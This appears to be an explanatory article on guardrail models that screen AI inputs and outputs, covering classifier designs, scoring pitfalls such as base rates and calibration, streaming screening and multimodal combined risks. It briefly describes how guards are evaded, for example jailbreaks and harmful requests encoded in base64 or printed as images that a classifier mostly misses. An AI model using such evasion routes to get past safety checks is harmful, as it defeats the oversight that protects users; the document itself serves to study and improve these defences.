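# Guardrail models for text, images, video and audio: from yes/no safety classifiers to models that explain their verdicts

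## What a guardrail model does and how it is scored

A guardrail model, or guard, is a separate model that judges whether an AI system's inputs or outputs break a safety policy. In the simplest case, its verdict is one word, safe or unsafe. Based on that verdict, the surrounding software passes the message on, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

Early guards read only text and gave only a label. Newer ones also take in images, video and audio, name the rule that an item breaks, and write an explanation or reasoning. Researchers disagree about how much the extra text improves the verdict. Following that dispute requires some care with the scores, because they depend heavily on the mix of items in the test.

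### Where the guard sits

A guardrail model can check the user's request (the prompt), the system's answer (the response), or both. Checking the prompt lets it block a request before the system writes anything, and checking the response lets it block an answer before the user sees it. A guard that checks only the prompt can miss an innocent-looking request that draws out a dangerous answer, and one that checks only the response can miss a harmful answer written in code words.

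*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaced two guards, one for the prompt and one for the answer, with a single guard that reads the whole exchange. The single guard checks the prompt first, then the answer as it is written, one batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, always in the context of the prompt. Its first version used about 50% more computing than the pair. Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba (2025), is also built to check an answer while the system is still writing it.

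The other way to stop harmful answers is to train the system itself to refuse. This safety training changes the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), it takes development time and computing power, can weaken the system's reasoning, and requires expensive retraining to fix flaws found later. With a guard, the owner can retrain or replace the guard without changing the system. A guard that checks the output can also keep working after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the system's safety training, because it only has to recognise the harmful answer. However, a guard is another model to run on every message and another source of mistakes.

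Developers can train a model to respond safely and also add layers that check its inputs and outputs. OpenAI does both, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

### Policies, categories and two different questions

An item is unsafe only under a policy, the written rules that define what counts as unsafe. Most policies divide harm into a list of categories, called a taxonomy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Its policy also defines what is unsafe within each category, sometimes in ways a newcomer would not expect. For example, if a user hints at self-harm, any answer that does not point to health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive.

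Llama Guard receives the policy as part of its input, along with the conversation. To train the model to follow the policy it is given, Inan and colleagues altered some of their training examples by removing the violated category from the policy and changing the correct label to "safe". The same words can therefore get opposite verdicts under two policies, which a company with several products needs. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the August 2026 announcement of a guard for text and images, gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. Shieldstral takes its policy as a plain yes/no question.

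Judging whether a user's request is harmful (prompt harmfulness) and judging whether the system's answer is harmful (response harmfulness) are separate tasks. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. The answer falls under criminal planning even though the question is safe. It is also common for a harmful request to get a safe answer because the system declines it. Some test suites add a third task, refusal detection, so that a guard does not mark such a refusal as a violation.

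A modality is a kind of input (text, image, video or audio). An omni-modal guard is a single model that handles all four. One reason to use such a guard is combined risk, where two inputs are harmless separately but harmful together.

### What goes into building one

Nearly all current guards start from a base model, a general network already trained on large amounts of data. Llama Guard started from the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama 2. The omni-modal OmniGuard started from Qwen2.5-Omni, which already handled text, images, video and audio.

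A language model works on tokens, so images and audio have to be converted before it can process them. A vision encoder typically cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, and an audio encoder does the same with short slices of sound. A further step maps these lists into the space in which the model represents words, so the model can process them much as it processes words. Video usually enters as a series of still frames, with or without the soundtrack.

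Supervised fine-tuning then turns the base model into a guard. The developer collects inputs paired with the outputs the guard should give, and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more likely. This can take relatively little data and computing. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 labelled pairs of prompts and responses, used three quarters of them for fine-tuning, and finished in 500 training steps on one machine with eight graphics processors.

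When a guard is trained to produce more than a label, a larger model usually writes the example outputs. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, is known as distillation. The teacher may write critiques, which are explanations that justify a verdict. OmniGuard was trained on critiques. The teacher may also write reasoning traces, which are text that a guard learns to produce before its verdict. A reasoning guard writes a trace every time, while a label-only guard gives its verdict without one.

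### A short history

The earliest guardrails were word lists and hand-written rules, which covered little and adapted badly when policies changed. Text classifiers that learned from labelled examples came next, including Perspective API, a Google service for spotting toxic comments, and the OpenAI moderation system that Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Inan and colleagues found these tools a poor fit for chat assistants because they enforced one fixed policy, ran on small models, and did not distinguish a user's request from an assistant's reply. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, addressed all three problems by using a large language model as the classifier. Guards for images with text followed in 2024, including Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing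 gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two reasoning guards that interpret whatever written policy a developer gives them. OmniGuard, the first guard for all four modalities, appeared in December 2025, and a second, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), followed two months later.

### The numbers

Scoring a guard requires items with known labels. Harmful items are the "positive" class, so each verdict is a true positive (harmful and flagged), a false negative (harmful but missed), a false positive (safe but flagged) or a true negative (safe and passed).

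Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a guard that flags everything gets a high F1 only if nearly everything is harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard flags. It differs from one minus precision, which is the share of flagged items that are safe.

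Most guards compute a score between 0 and 1 before they output a word. Llama Guard uses the probability of its first output token as the score, while Shieldstral compares the scores of "yes" and "no". The operator treats an item as unsafe if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on what happens to flagged items. Cunningham and colleagues ran a first guard that uses little compute over all traffic and let it flag about 10%, because a flag at that stage only sends the exchange to a better guard. Where a flag meant a refusal, they set the threshold so that the guard flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

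A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, for example, 90% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is calculated by sorting verdicts into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a bin's average confidence is 95% but only 80% of its verdicts are correct, its gap is 15 points.

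Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration error for nine guards on twelve datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and several of the guards gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. Even a guard with a high F1 can be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with a calibration error of 34.9%. This is a problem for anyone who reads a score of 0.95 as "almost certainly harmful" and skips human review on that basis. An operator who only needs a cut-off can tolerate the error, since a threshold uses the order of the scores and not their literal values.

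### Why a good benchmark score can mean a bad alarm

If a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 100,000 items, half of them harmful, it catches 45,000 of the 50,000 harmful items and wrongly flags 500 of the 50,000 safe ones. Its precision is 45,000 / 45,500, or 98.9%, and its F1 is about 94%.

Suppose the same guard screens 100,000 items, of which 0.5% are harmful. It catches 90% of the 500 harmful items (450) and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,500 safe ones (995). Of its 1,445 flags, 450 are right, so precision is 31% and F1 is about 46%.

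The guard is the same in both batches. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the mix of harmful and safe items, because each is calculated from one class only. Precision does depend on the mix, because it is the share of flagged items that are harmful. When safe items outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms relative to the number of correct flags. This lowers F1 too, since F1 is calculated partly from precision. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The guard is right on 99.0% of the second batch, but a guard that never flagged anything would be right on 99.5%.

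The half-percent figure is invented, but not unrealistic. Markov and colleagues sampled prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's models and found self-harm in 0.04% of them and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. A guard with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, looking only for self-harm, would catch 36 cases in 100,000 prompts and raise about 1,000 false alarms. To restore precision to 90% in the half-percent stream without losing recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, a twentieth of its original value. Some deployed systems do operate in that range. Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which guards against a narrow set of weapons topics, flags 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

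Benchmarks have a very different mix of safe and harmful items, and some contain no safe items at all. The table below shows the F1 scores that two imaginary guards would get on four common test sets, calculated from the counts of safe and harmful prompts that Liu and colleagues list. Both guards have 90% recall, but one has a 1% false-positive rate and the other has a 9% rate. The last row shows their scores on the half-percent stream.

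| Test set | Safe / harmful | Share harmful | F1 at 1% false positives | F1 at 9% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | 0 / 239 | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| WildGuardMix prompts | 971 / 754 | 43.7% | 94.1% | 89.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 / 522 | 31.1% | 93.6% | 85.7% |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 / 362 | 12.7% | 91.4% | 71.4% |
| Half-percent stream | 99,500 / 500 | 0.5% | 46.3% | 9.1% |

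HarmBench does not penalize false alarms, so the two guards score the same on it, as would a third that flagged every safe message. Their scores on WildGuardMix differ by five points. In the stream, one guard raises enough false alarms to be a nuisance, and the other raises so many that it is close to useless.

So an F1 score depends on both the guard and the test set. Readers can use it, with some caution, to compare two guards tested on the same items, but mostly not to compare one guard's results on two benchmarks. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger of its two guards an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI Moderation and 79.3% on ToxicChat. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the guard did worse on ToxicChat, because that set has far fewer harmful items, and the table shows that the mix alone can lower F1 by much more than 3.6 points. Some summary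 scores that cover every threshold also depend on the mix. Inan and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, where a guard that scores items at random gets roughly the share of harmful items in the set.

Recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate is more useful to an operator than F1, and it can separate guards that F1 cannot. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a small label-only guard with a larger reasoning guard. Their average F1 scores were 82.9% and 82.1%, but at a 1% false-positive rate the small guard had 44.8% recall and the larger one 10.1%. The 90% recall in the worked example was therefore generous. In that example's stream, where 0.5% of items are harmful, the small guard would catch 224 harmful items and the larger one about 50, each with the same 995 false alarms.

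A false-positive rate like the 1% above depends on which safe items the testers chose. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a detector that wrongly flags between 1.1% and 1.4% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the underlying language model. It flags no mathematics problems, but between 3% and 6% of the prompts in Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The XSTest benchmark includes safe prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flags 4.8% of those safe prompts, which the paper presents as low. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards and singles out one for low error in both directions on prompts. That guard misses 9.6% of the harmful prompts and flags 9.1% of the safe ones, roughly matching the right-hand column of the table. None of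 these rates applies directly to a live product, whose safe traffic may be easier to classify or more unusual than the test's.

A fixed threshold can also produce a different false-positive rate after the underlying model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem in probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in the half-percent stream would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of about 1,000. The probes' ability to rank harmful items above safe ones barely changed in the main comparisons, so checking only ranking quality would have missed the failure. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts, with no new labels, brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of the study's first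 phase.

Average scores can also hide higher error rates for some groups. In November 2026 OpenAI published precision and recall for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that its main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. They argue that organisations can use such figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish these figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their tools do better.

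## How a classifier reaches a verdict in one pass

A label-only guard runs an item through its network once and calculates a verdict from the numbers it outputs. Developers get the verdict in three main ways. They compare the scores a language model gives to words such as "safe" and "unsafe", train a small output layer to classify the item, or skip the separate guard and train a small classifier on the internal activations of the system they want to protect.

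### Comparing the scores of two words

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. A chatbot picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats this hundreds of times. A guard can stop after the first token. Its input contains the policy, the item to check and a request for a verdict, so the next token should be "safe" or "unsafe", and only those two logits matter.

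Suppose "unsafe" has a score of 2.0 and "safe" has 0.5. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing by the total:

p(unsafe) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82

Only the gap between the scores matters, so 7.0 and 5.5 would also give 0.82. A gap of 3 gives 0.95. Given the calibration errors described earlier, a result of 0.82 doesn't mean the guard is right 82% of the time.

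Mistral AI's Shieldstral, which has three billion parameters (weights), applies the same formula to "yes" and "no". Each request contains a yes/no question and an instruction that sets the context and strictness. With a different question, the same model can detect refusals instead of harm. Such a model may memorise the policies in its training data and respond little to the wording of the question. To prevent this, Mistral AI wrote sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite safe text so that it broke one policy but not a similar one. A guard can label the text correctly under both policies only if it distinguishes between them. Mistral AI reports that Shieldstral matches or outperforms open guards up to seven times its size, and that it runs on one graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

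The method also works with more than two answers. Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper* describes Clef-omni, a model that accepts text, images, audio and video and gives a probability for every allowed answer in one pass. The answers can be yes and no, options from a list, or levels on a scale. Clef-omni is fast because it never writes text. It takes about 20 milliseconds for a text request, under 100 for an image or audio clip, and about 300 for a 21-second video with sound. According to gen-ai.news' *Meet Cloudflare Clef-omni* (2026), which reported the release in October, Cloudflare built it on Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about three billion parameters in each pass.

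Cloudflare suggests using its models to score user submissions against a policy, but the benchmarks it lists for Clef-omni give little evidence of how well it would catch harmful content. They cover tasks such as calling software functions, sorting bank customers' questions and matching shopping searches to products. The closest to safety is a phishing test, on which Clef-omni's accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 79.6% for Clef, a related model without audio or video.

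### Training a new output layer

Just before it scores the vocabulary, a language model has a vector (typically a few thousand numbers) for each token it has read. It multiplies the last token's vector by a large matrix with one row per vocabulary entry to get the logits. A guard that compares "safe" with "unsafe" therefore uses two rows of that matrix. A developer can instead replace the matrix with a much smaller one, called a classification head, that has one row per verdict, and train it on labelled examples.

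The head needs a single vector for the whole item, so the developer has to pool the vectors of the individual tokens. One way is to average them. Another is to take the last one, which in a model that reads from left to right is the only vector that can reflect the entire text. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of its guard, Stream, that judges a prompt from the vector at the marker ending the user's message. It computes

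x = LayerNorm(W₁h), then y = softmax(W₂x)

where h is the pooled vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices learned in training, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. The result, y, holds one probability for each level of severity. A parallel matrix gives the harm category. During training, the category counts only for items that are not safe, since a safe item has no category to learn.

Adding an output to a classification head requires collecting labels and retraining, while a guard that scores words can take a new policy in its input. A classification head is still a strong choice when the policy is stable and labels are plentiful. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its reasoning guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

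### Using the protected model's own activity

The protected system already turns each prompt into vectors in order to answer it. *MULTIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) feeds those vectors to a small classifier, which avoids running a separate guard. Its abstract still uses the method's original name, OmniGuard, but the later omni-modal OmniGuard is a different system.

A large model has dozens of layers, each with its own vectors, and the method depends on picking a good one. Verma and colleagues wanted a layer where a sentence has nearly the same vector in any language, so that a classifier could recognise harm in languages missing from its training data. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

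U-Score = average similarity of sentences and their translations − average similarity of unrelated pairs

If translations averaged 0.8 and unrelated pairs 0.3, a layer's U-Score would be 0.5. In Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. The same procedure works for images, with captions in place of translations.

MultiGuard averages the chosen layer's vectors over all the tokens in the prompt and passes the result to a network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units. Only this small network needs training. Verma and colleagues trained it on 2,800 English examples and their translations into half of 73 languages, 20 of which were ciphers such as base64, a way of encoding text. Using layer 57 instead of the last layer raised average accuracy on four test sets from 59.1% to 73.4%.

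MultiGuard's headline result is a gain of 11.57 percentage points in accuracy over the strongest earlier guard on multilingual text. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the figure matches MultiGuard's average lead over PolyGuard across 13 test sets. The stricter version of another guard, AegisGuard, had a higher average than PolyGuard, and MultiGuard leads it by about 5 points.

Most of the test sets also cannot be used to measure false alarms. One classifier in the comparison flagged almost nothing and scored below 1% on nine of the 13 sets, so those nine must consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, and accuracy on them is the same as recall. On the other four, which include safe items, PolyGuard beat MultiGuard by roughly 1.5 to 3 points. MultiGuard's advantage seems to be in catching harmful prompts in ciphers and less common languages.

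MultiGuard took 0.04 seconds on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. The fastest separate guard took 4.85 seconds, about 120 times as long, and Llama Guard 3 took 87. The 0.04 seconds covers only the small classifier, because the large model has to read each prompt anyway. An operator who wants to reject prompts before they reach the large model would not get this speed-up.

The method also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out systems available only through a company's interface. If the underlying model can't interpret an input, the classifier is likely to miss any harm in it. When Verma and colleagues encoded harmful requests in base64 and printed them as images, MultiGuard detected 0.4% of them. Because the classifier depends on one model's vectors, updating that model can also change the classifier's false-positive rate.

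### Images, and a guard given the wrong task

A vision encoder might divide a 336-by-336-pixel image into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 pixels square. The guard then receives the image as 576 vectors, in the same sequence as the words of the question.

Attention, which lets each position in the sequence draw on others, brings information from both the image patches and the words into the last position. The guard can then compare "yes" with "no" or apply a classification head, as it would for text.

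MultiGuard handles images in the same way, using vectors from layer 22 of the image-and-text model Molmo-7B. It caught 95.4% of harmful pairs of an image and a request, while VLMGuard, trained on the same data, caught 88.7%. However, the training data had 3,024 harmful pairs and only 517 harmless ones, which all came from one dataset, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise that dataset. Verma and colleagues report only the share of harmful pairs caught, so their results cannot rule this out.

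A guard that accepts images may still be unable to moderate images on their own. Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations that include an image. When Zhu and colleagues gave it only images, from three test sets, it labelled every image safe. Its F1 score was 0 on all three sets, but its accuracy averaged 64.2% because most of the images were safe.

LlavaGuard, built to assess images themselves, shows the opposite weakness. The table combines Zhu and colleagues' results on images alone with Verma and colleagues' results on images that come with a request or contain one as text.

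| Guard | Images alone, average F1 | Harmful image-and-request pairs caught | Harmful requests printed as images, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| LlavaGuard | 70.9% | 18.5% | 2.3% |

Which guard is better depends on whether an operator screens uploaded photos or chats that contain photos. A label such as "supports images" would not help an operator choose between the two guards.

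A newer guard model can perform worse on text than its predecessor. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and reads both text and images. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives it an average F1 of 75.9% for English prompts and 67.5% for English responses, compared with 79.4% and 70.7% for the older Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 also scored higher on the report's Chinese and multilingual averages. A competitor ran these tests, and they cover only text, so they would not show any improvement on images.

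### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a guard with any of these designs scores four harmful items at 0.97, 0.82, 0.55 and 0.30, and six safe ones at 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Threshold | Harmful items caught | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

No threshold separates the two groups, because one safe item scores higher than two of the harmful ones. The operator can choose which mistakes to accept by moving the threshold, but only a better guard could separate the groups.

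If the scores are well calibrated, the losses from the two kinds of mistake determine the best threshold. Let M be the loss from missing a harmful item and F the loss from a false alarm. Flagging an item with probability p of being harmful is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. If the guard is poorly calibrated, this formula gives the wrong threshold, and the operator has to test thresholds on labelled items from its own traffic.

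Such labels are hard to get. Reviewers normally see only what the guard flags, so they can measure its precision but not how much harm it missed. OpenAI's (2026) card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images therefore separates offline from online evaluation, and has a section on how to understand precision in the online results. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that OpenAI got access to restricted data from past cases for the offline evaluation through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

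OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier flagged an estimated 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abuse images. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, its precision was 10%. The new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, for a precision of 19%. An image flagged by the new classifier is therefore about twice as likely to show abuse. This ratio is the same whatever the old tool's precision was, so other companies can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect.

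Two companies that tested the classifier early reported figures that aren't really comparable. At fal, which hosts image- and video-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags, which should have higher precision, while invideo AI's counts bans, which need not follow from every correct flag.

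### A middle tier between safe and unsafe

Some disagreements between a guard and a benchmark arise because their policies differ, so no threshold chosen on one benchmark will suit all benchmarks. Gen, the main version of Qwen3Guard, writes its verdict in words and has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. Operators can treat this label as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading).

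The Qwen team had few examples that people had marked as controversial, so it created the label from disagreements between models. It had noticed that the share of safe examples in the training data changes how permissive a model becomes. It split its data in half, varied that share to train a strict and a permissive model on each half, and had each pair label the other half. Items on which the pair disagreed were labeled controversial.

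The two readings can give very different F1 scores. On ToxicChat, the largest version, with eight billion parameters, scores 82.8% with the loose reading and 68.9% with the strict one. On the Aegis prompt set, it scores 76.0% with the loose reading and 91.4% with the strict one. The guard's labels are identical under both readings, so the difference comes entirely from how well each reading matches the benchmark's policy.

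Policies seem to differ more over prompts than over responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that some benchmark designers let borderline prompts through and trust the system to answer safely, while others want to block them.

The middle tier also makes Qwen3Guard's headline score look better than it is. The report gives this version an average F1 of 90.0% on seven English prompt benchmarks, but that figure uses whichever reading scores higher on each benchmark. With a single reading throughout, the average is 86.2% (strict) or 86.3% (loose), slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%. Choosing the reading this way is reasonable for an operator who knows in advance how strict its policy is, but an operator with mixed traffic shouldn't expect 90%. The result on English responses is more solid, since both readings average above 82% and the best earlier guard in the comparison reached 79.9%.

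The label-only design performs well on text prompts even when the same reading is used throughout. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports an average F1 of 84.33% for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with the loose reading and 83.75% for its own three-billion-parameter reasoning guard.

### Screening a reply as it streams

Chat systems usually show a reply as they generate it, so a guard that waits for the complete text may give its verdict after the user has read the harmful part. One solution is to run an ordinary guard repeatedly on the text so far, but this takes much more computation. If the guard checks every 32 tokens and starts from the beginning each time, it processes 16,896 tokens to screen a 1,024-token reply.

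The Stream version of Qwen3Guard keeps its earlier calculations, so it processes each token only once. A classification head gives a verdict at every token. In the Qwen team's tests, processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the reply.

Training this head requires a label for every token, but most datasets have only one label per reply. To find the token where each reply turns harmful, the Qwen team cut the reply off after a given token and had several language models continue it. The token became a candidate if Gen classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial. Language models sometimes continue harmless text in harmful ways, so the team kept a candidate only if a large model also classified the cut-off text alone as harmful. The first token that met both conditions and every token after it got the reply's original label.

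A verdict at every token also creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token in a harmless reply had an independent 0.01% chance of being wrongly flagged, a reply of 1,000 tokens would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. Stream therefore flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. This would almost eliminate false alarms if errors were independent, but a phrase that causes a false flag at one token will often cause another at the next, so the benefit is smaller. Streaming guards in general have this problem. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several of them, counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point.

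Judging partial text reduces accuracy somewhat. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average loss of around two points of F1. The largest version's average on English responses fell from 83.9% to 81.1%. The smallest version's average on a multilingual set of prompts fell much more, from 74.8% to 64.4%.

To measure how quickly Stream reacts, annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 replies. In nearly 86% of them, Stream's first flag fell within that sentence. An application that holds back each sentence until the guard has checked it could therefore stop most such replies before the user sees anything harmful, with only a short delay. Replies that include the system's reasoning are harder to screen, because reasoning tends to be long and loosely organised. Stream detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such replies, so holding back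 one sentence at a time would often not be enough.

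## Why separate checks on text and images miss combined risks

Separate text and image guards miss harm that arises only from the combination of text and image, because each guard checks only one part of the message. Blocking a message if either guard flags it works when the text or the image is harmful by itself. Making the two guards more accurate does not help with combined risks.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of the text "I want to fly" sent with a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest that someone is thinking of jumping. The table below adds a second text and a second photo. Of the four possible pairs, only the original is unsafe.

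| | Person on a rooftop | Person at an airport |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to fly" | Unsafe | Safe |
| "Will it rain today?" | Safe | Safe |

### Why combining two verdicts fails

Separate checks catch the unsafe pair only if the text check flags "I want to fly" or the image check flags the rooftop. The text check never receives the photo, so if it flags "I want to fly", it also flags the same words from the traveller at the airport. If the image check flags the rooftop, it also flags the photo when the person there asks about the rain. Any two separate checks that catch the unsafe pair will therefore flag at least one safe pair too, wherever the operator sets their thresholds.

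Treating a pair as unsafe only when both checks flag it classifies every pair in this table correctly. The text check flags "I want to fly", the image check flags the rooftop, and only the unsafe pair triggers both. But each check must then flag content that is harmless alone, and the operator would still need ordinary checks for messages in which one part is harmful by itself.

The rule breaks down when a second unsafe pair sits diagonally opposite the first.

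| | Person on a rooftop | Person in a full bath |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to fly" | Unsafe | Safe |
| "I'm about to plug in my hairdryer" | Safe | Unsafe |

To catch both unsafe pairs, the text check must flag both texts and the image check must flag both photos. Both checks then flag all four pairs, including the safe ones.

Adding up scores instead of verdicts doesn't help either. Suppose the two texts have scores t₁ and t₂, the two photos have scores p₁ and p₂, and the software flags a pair when its total is above c. Catching both unsafe pairs requires t₁ + p₁ > c and t₂ + p₂ > c, so the four scores must add up to more than 2c. Passing both safe pairs requires t₁ + p₂ ≤ c and t₂ + p₁ ≤ c, so the same four scores must add up to 2c or less, which contradicts the first requirement.

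The software could judge these four pairs correctly if each check sorted its inputs into two groups, but two groups are too few once a third text is dangerous only with a third photo. For the four pairs, flying and the rooftop would go in group A, the hairdryer and the bath would go in group B, and the software would flag a pair when the groups match. With a third text, two of the three texts must share a group, so the software treats them identically even though they are dangerous with different photos. Adding groups lets the software handle more texts, but texts that are dangerous with different photos still need different groups. For real messages, the text check would need so many groups that it would be passing on something close to the text's meaning.

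A guard therefore has to assess the text and image together, so that the same change to the text can raise the risk with one photo and lower it with another. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests guards for this with sets that pair each of two images with each of two requests. A guard can still encode text and images separately, as long as it keeps the relevant details of both until it has compared them.

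### How accuracy falls on combinations

Every item in SIUO, a benchmark from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), pairs an image with a text to create a combined risk. People wrote 167 of the items. For the others, GPT-4o proposed questions and people selected and edited them, which yielded only 102 good items from 2,000 photos.

The safety filters built into the GPT-4V and Gemini services rated about 95% and 96% of SIUO's entries as safe, as the argument above predicts for checks that look for harmful content in each input. The models behind such filters often gave unsafe answers. Human judges rated only 53% of GPT-4V's answers safe, the best result among 15 models, all of them chat assistants rather than guard models. Thirteen of the 15 scored below 50%.

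*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) measured more directly how much performance falls from single inputs to combinations. It used 8,187 image-text pairs, each with a different real image. Annotators labelled the image alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers content that touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent, such as a question about a violent historical event.

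When the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, models labelled about 90% of the pairs correctly. When both parts were safe but the pair was unsafe, accuracy was between 20% and 55%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three labels. The models also tended to call safe or borderline pairs unsafe if either part was unsafe. A system that flags a message when either check fires makes the same error.

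In 34% of the wrong verdicts on image-text pairs, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly when it received them separately. Those errors come from combining the two. In the rest, the model had misjudged at least one part, so judging single inputs more accurately might prevent some of these errors.

When borderline cases were counted as safe, the best of 17 models reached an F1 of 74.6%, compared with 91% for the human annotators. The human score is slightly inflated because Palaskar and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own label.

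### One request in two scenes

SIUO has no safe items, so it cannot measure false alarms. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents MSSBench, which puts the same request in a safe scene and an unsafe one. For example, a user asks how to practise running, with a photo of either a clear walkway or the edge of a cliff. The benchmark has 1,960 request-image pairs: 1,200 for chat assistants and 760 for household robots.

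In 2024 the models mostly answered the request whatever the photo showed. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) tested newer models on the chat items and found much higher accuracy on unsafe scenes. They also tested a rule that labels an image unsafe if its longest side is over 640 pixels.

| Chat items in MSSBench | Safe scenes correct | Unsafe scenes correct |
|---|---|---|
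| GPT-4o (2024) | 98.8% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 94.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 84.8% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 94.3% | 82.5% |
| Image-size rule | 93.0% | 71.7% |

The results from the two years are not strictly comparable. Zhou and colleagues judged the models' answers to the user, while Barrios and Barrios scored safe-or-unsafe labels, which is closer to a guard model's task.

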